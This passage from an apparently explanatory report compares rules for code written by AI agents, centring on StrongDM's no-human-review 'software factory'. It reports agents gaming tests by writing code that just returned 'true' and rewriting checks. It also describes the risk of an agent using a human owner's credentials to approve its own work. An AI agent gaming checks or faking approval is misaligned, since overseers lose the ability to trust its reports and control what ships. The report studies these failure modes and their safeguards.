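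Anthropic gives customers more conservative advice in its training material. It tells them to assign a human owner to every part of the code and to keep the owners' login credentials away from agents. Otherwise, an agent could use an owner's account to approve its own work, and the record would show a human approval.

### Code that nobody reads

StrongDM, a company whose software controls who can access which systems, went furthest in removing people from coding. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), its co-founder and technology chief, Justin McCarthy, sets out two rules for a three-person team: people must not write the code or review it.

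At first the team relied on ordinary tests, but the agents soon cheated by writing code that just returned "true". The team replaced the tests with scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the codebase so that agents can't rewrite them, which gives some of the protection of hidden tests. Agents built imitations of the services that StrongDM's software connects to, such as Slack and the login service Okta, so that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour. A language model judges the runs, and the team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

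This removes the easiest ways to cheat, but scenarios, like hidden tests, are less useful if agents can keep retrying against them. The satisfaction score also counts all failures equally. If 990 of 1,000 simulated requests end well, the other ten might be slow responses or cases where former employees could still open confidential files.

Agents might also build the same mistake into both the product and the imitated services, for example if they misread how Okta withdraws access. As a partial safeguard, StrongDM's team required the imitations to work with widely used public software written for the real services, according to Willison (2026) in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. That software is independent evidence of how the services behave, although it may not cover every rare case.

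When Willison, a programmer, visited the team in October 2025, three months after it had formed, it already had working demonstrations. The team later released a system for storing AI conversations, written in about 32,000 lines of code. These results show that a small team can build software this way, but McCarthy's account contains no defect rates or comparison with reviewed code, so it offers little evidence of how often that software fails.

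The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI has room for improvement. Willison puts that at $20,000 per engineer per month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that responsibility becomes hard to trace when no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the replica. This may slightly overstate the case, because McCarthy shows an interface for curating and shaping scenarios, which suggests that people influence them. The company can still compensate a customer, and the three engineers chose the method. But after a failure, it would be hard to tell who could have caught the fault.

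StrongDM's choice looks more reasonable when the alternative is human review that has become a formality. In *Code review is theater now*, Bristowe argues that nobody can find every bug in a 40,000-line change, so automatic checks should decide whether code is fit to release. Bristowe works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, but the argument fits the evidence that reviewers approve many changes without comment. Bristowe would still keep human review, because people need to recognise when a whole approach is wrong and junior engineers learn from reading code.

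Bristowe also cites a Faros AI analysis of more than 10,000 developers in which incidents per merged change rose by 242.7%. That conflicts with Anthropic's falling reversal rate. Differences in how the code was checked may explain the conflict, but neither figure comes from a controlled comparison.

Anthropic's team and StrongDM differ mainly in which code they accept without reading. A fault in StrongDM's product could give an outsider access to a customer's systems, so Anthropic's rules would presumably require two approvals for that kind of code. StrongDM's method would be easier to defend for the documentation and internal features at Anthropic's lowest risk level.

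### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who may produce | Who checks | Who approves | Who answers | If someone breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | A person with any tool | The contributor, then maintainers | Maintainers | The contributor | Maintainers demand a justification; moderators can lock the discussion |
| Linux kernel | A person with any tool; agents may not submit | The submitter, then maintainers | Maintainers | The person who signs | No stated penalty |
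| *Human Responsible* template | A person who can explain every line | The contributor, then maintainers | Maintainers | The contributor | Closure on suspicion; bans for repeated or deliberate violations |
| Amazon (reported, and denied by Amazon) | Engineers with AI tools | A senior engineer | A senior engineer, for AI-assisted changes by less senior staff | Not reported | Not reported |
| Docusign | Engineers and agents | Tests, an AI reviewer, then people | Human reviewers | Human reviewers | Not reported |
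| GitHub's Copilot agent | Copilot, at a developer's request | Copilot's reviewer by default, then a person | Someone other than the requester, where the project requires approval | Left to the project | GitHub blocks the merge |
| Anthropic's Claude Code team | Mostly Claude | Automatic tests and several AI reviewers | Nobody, one person or two, depending on risk | The author and the engineer on call monitor the result | Unresolved findings block the merge |
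| StrongDM's AI team | Agents only | Agents, against scenarios | No person approves the code | The company, though tracing a fault is hard | Not reported |
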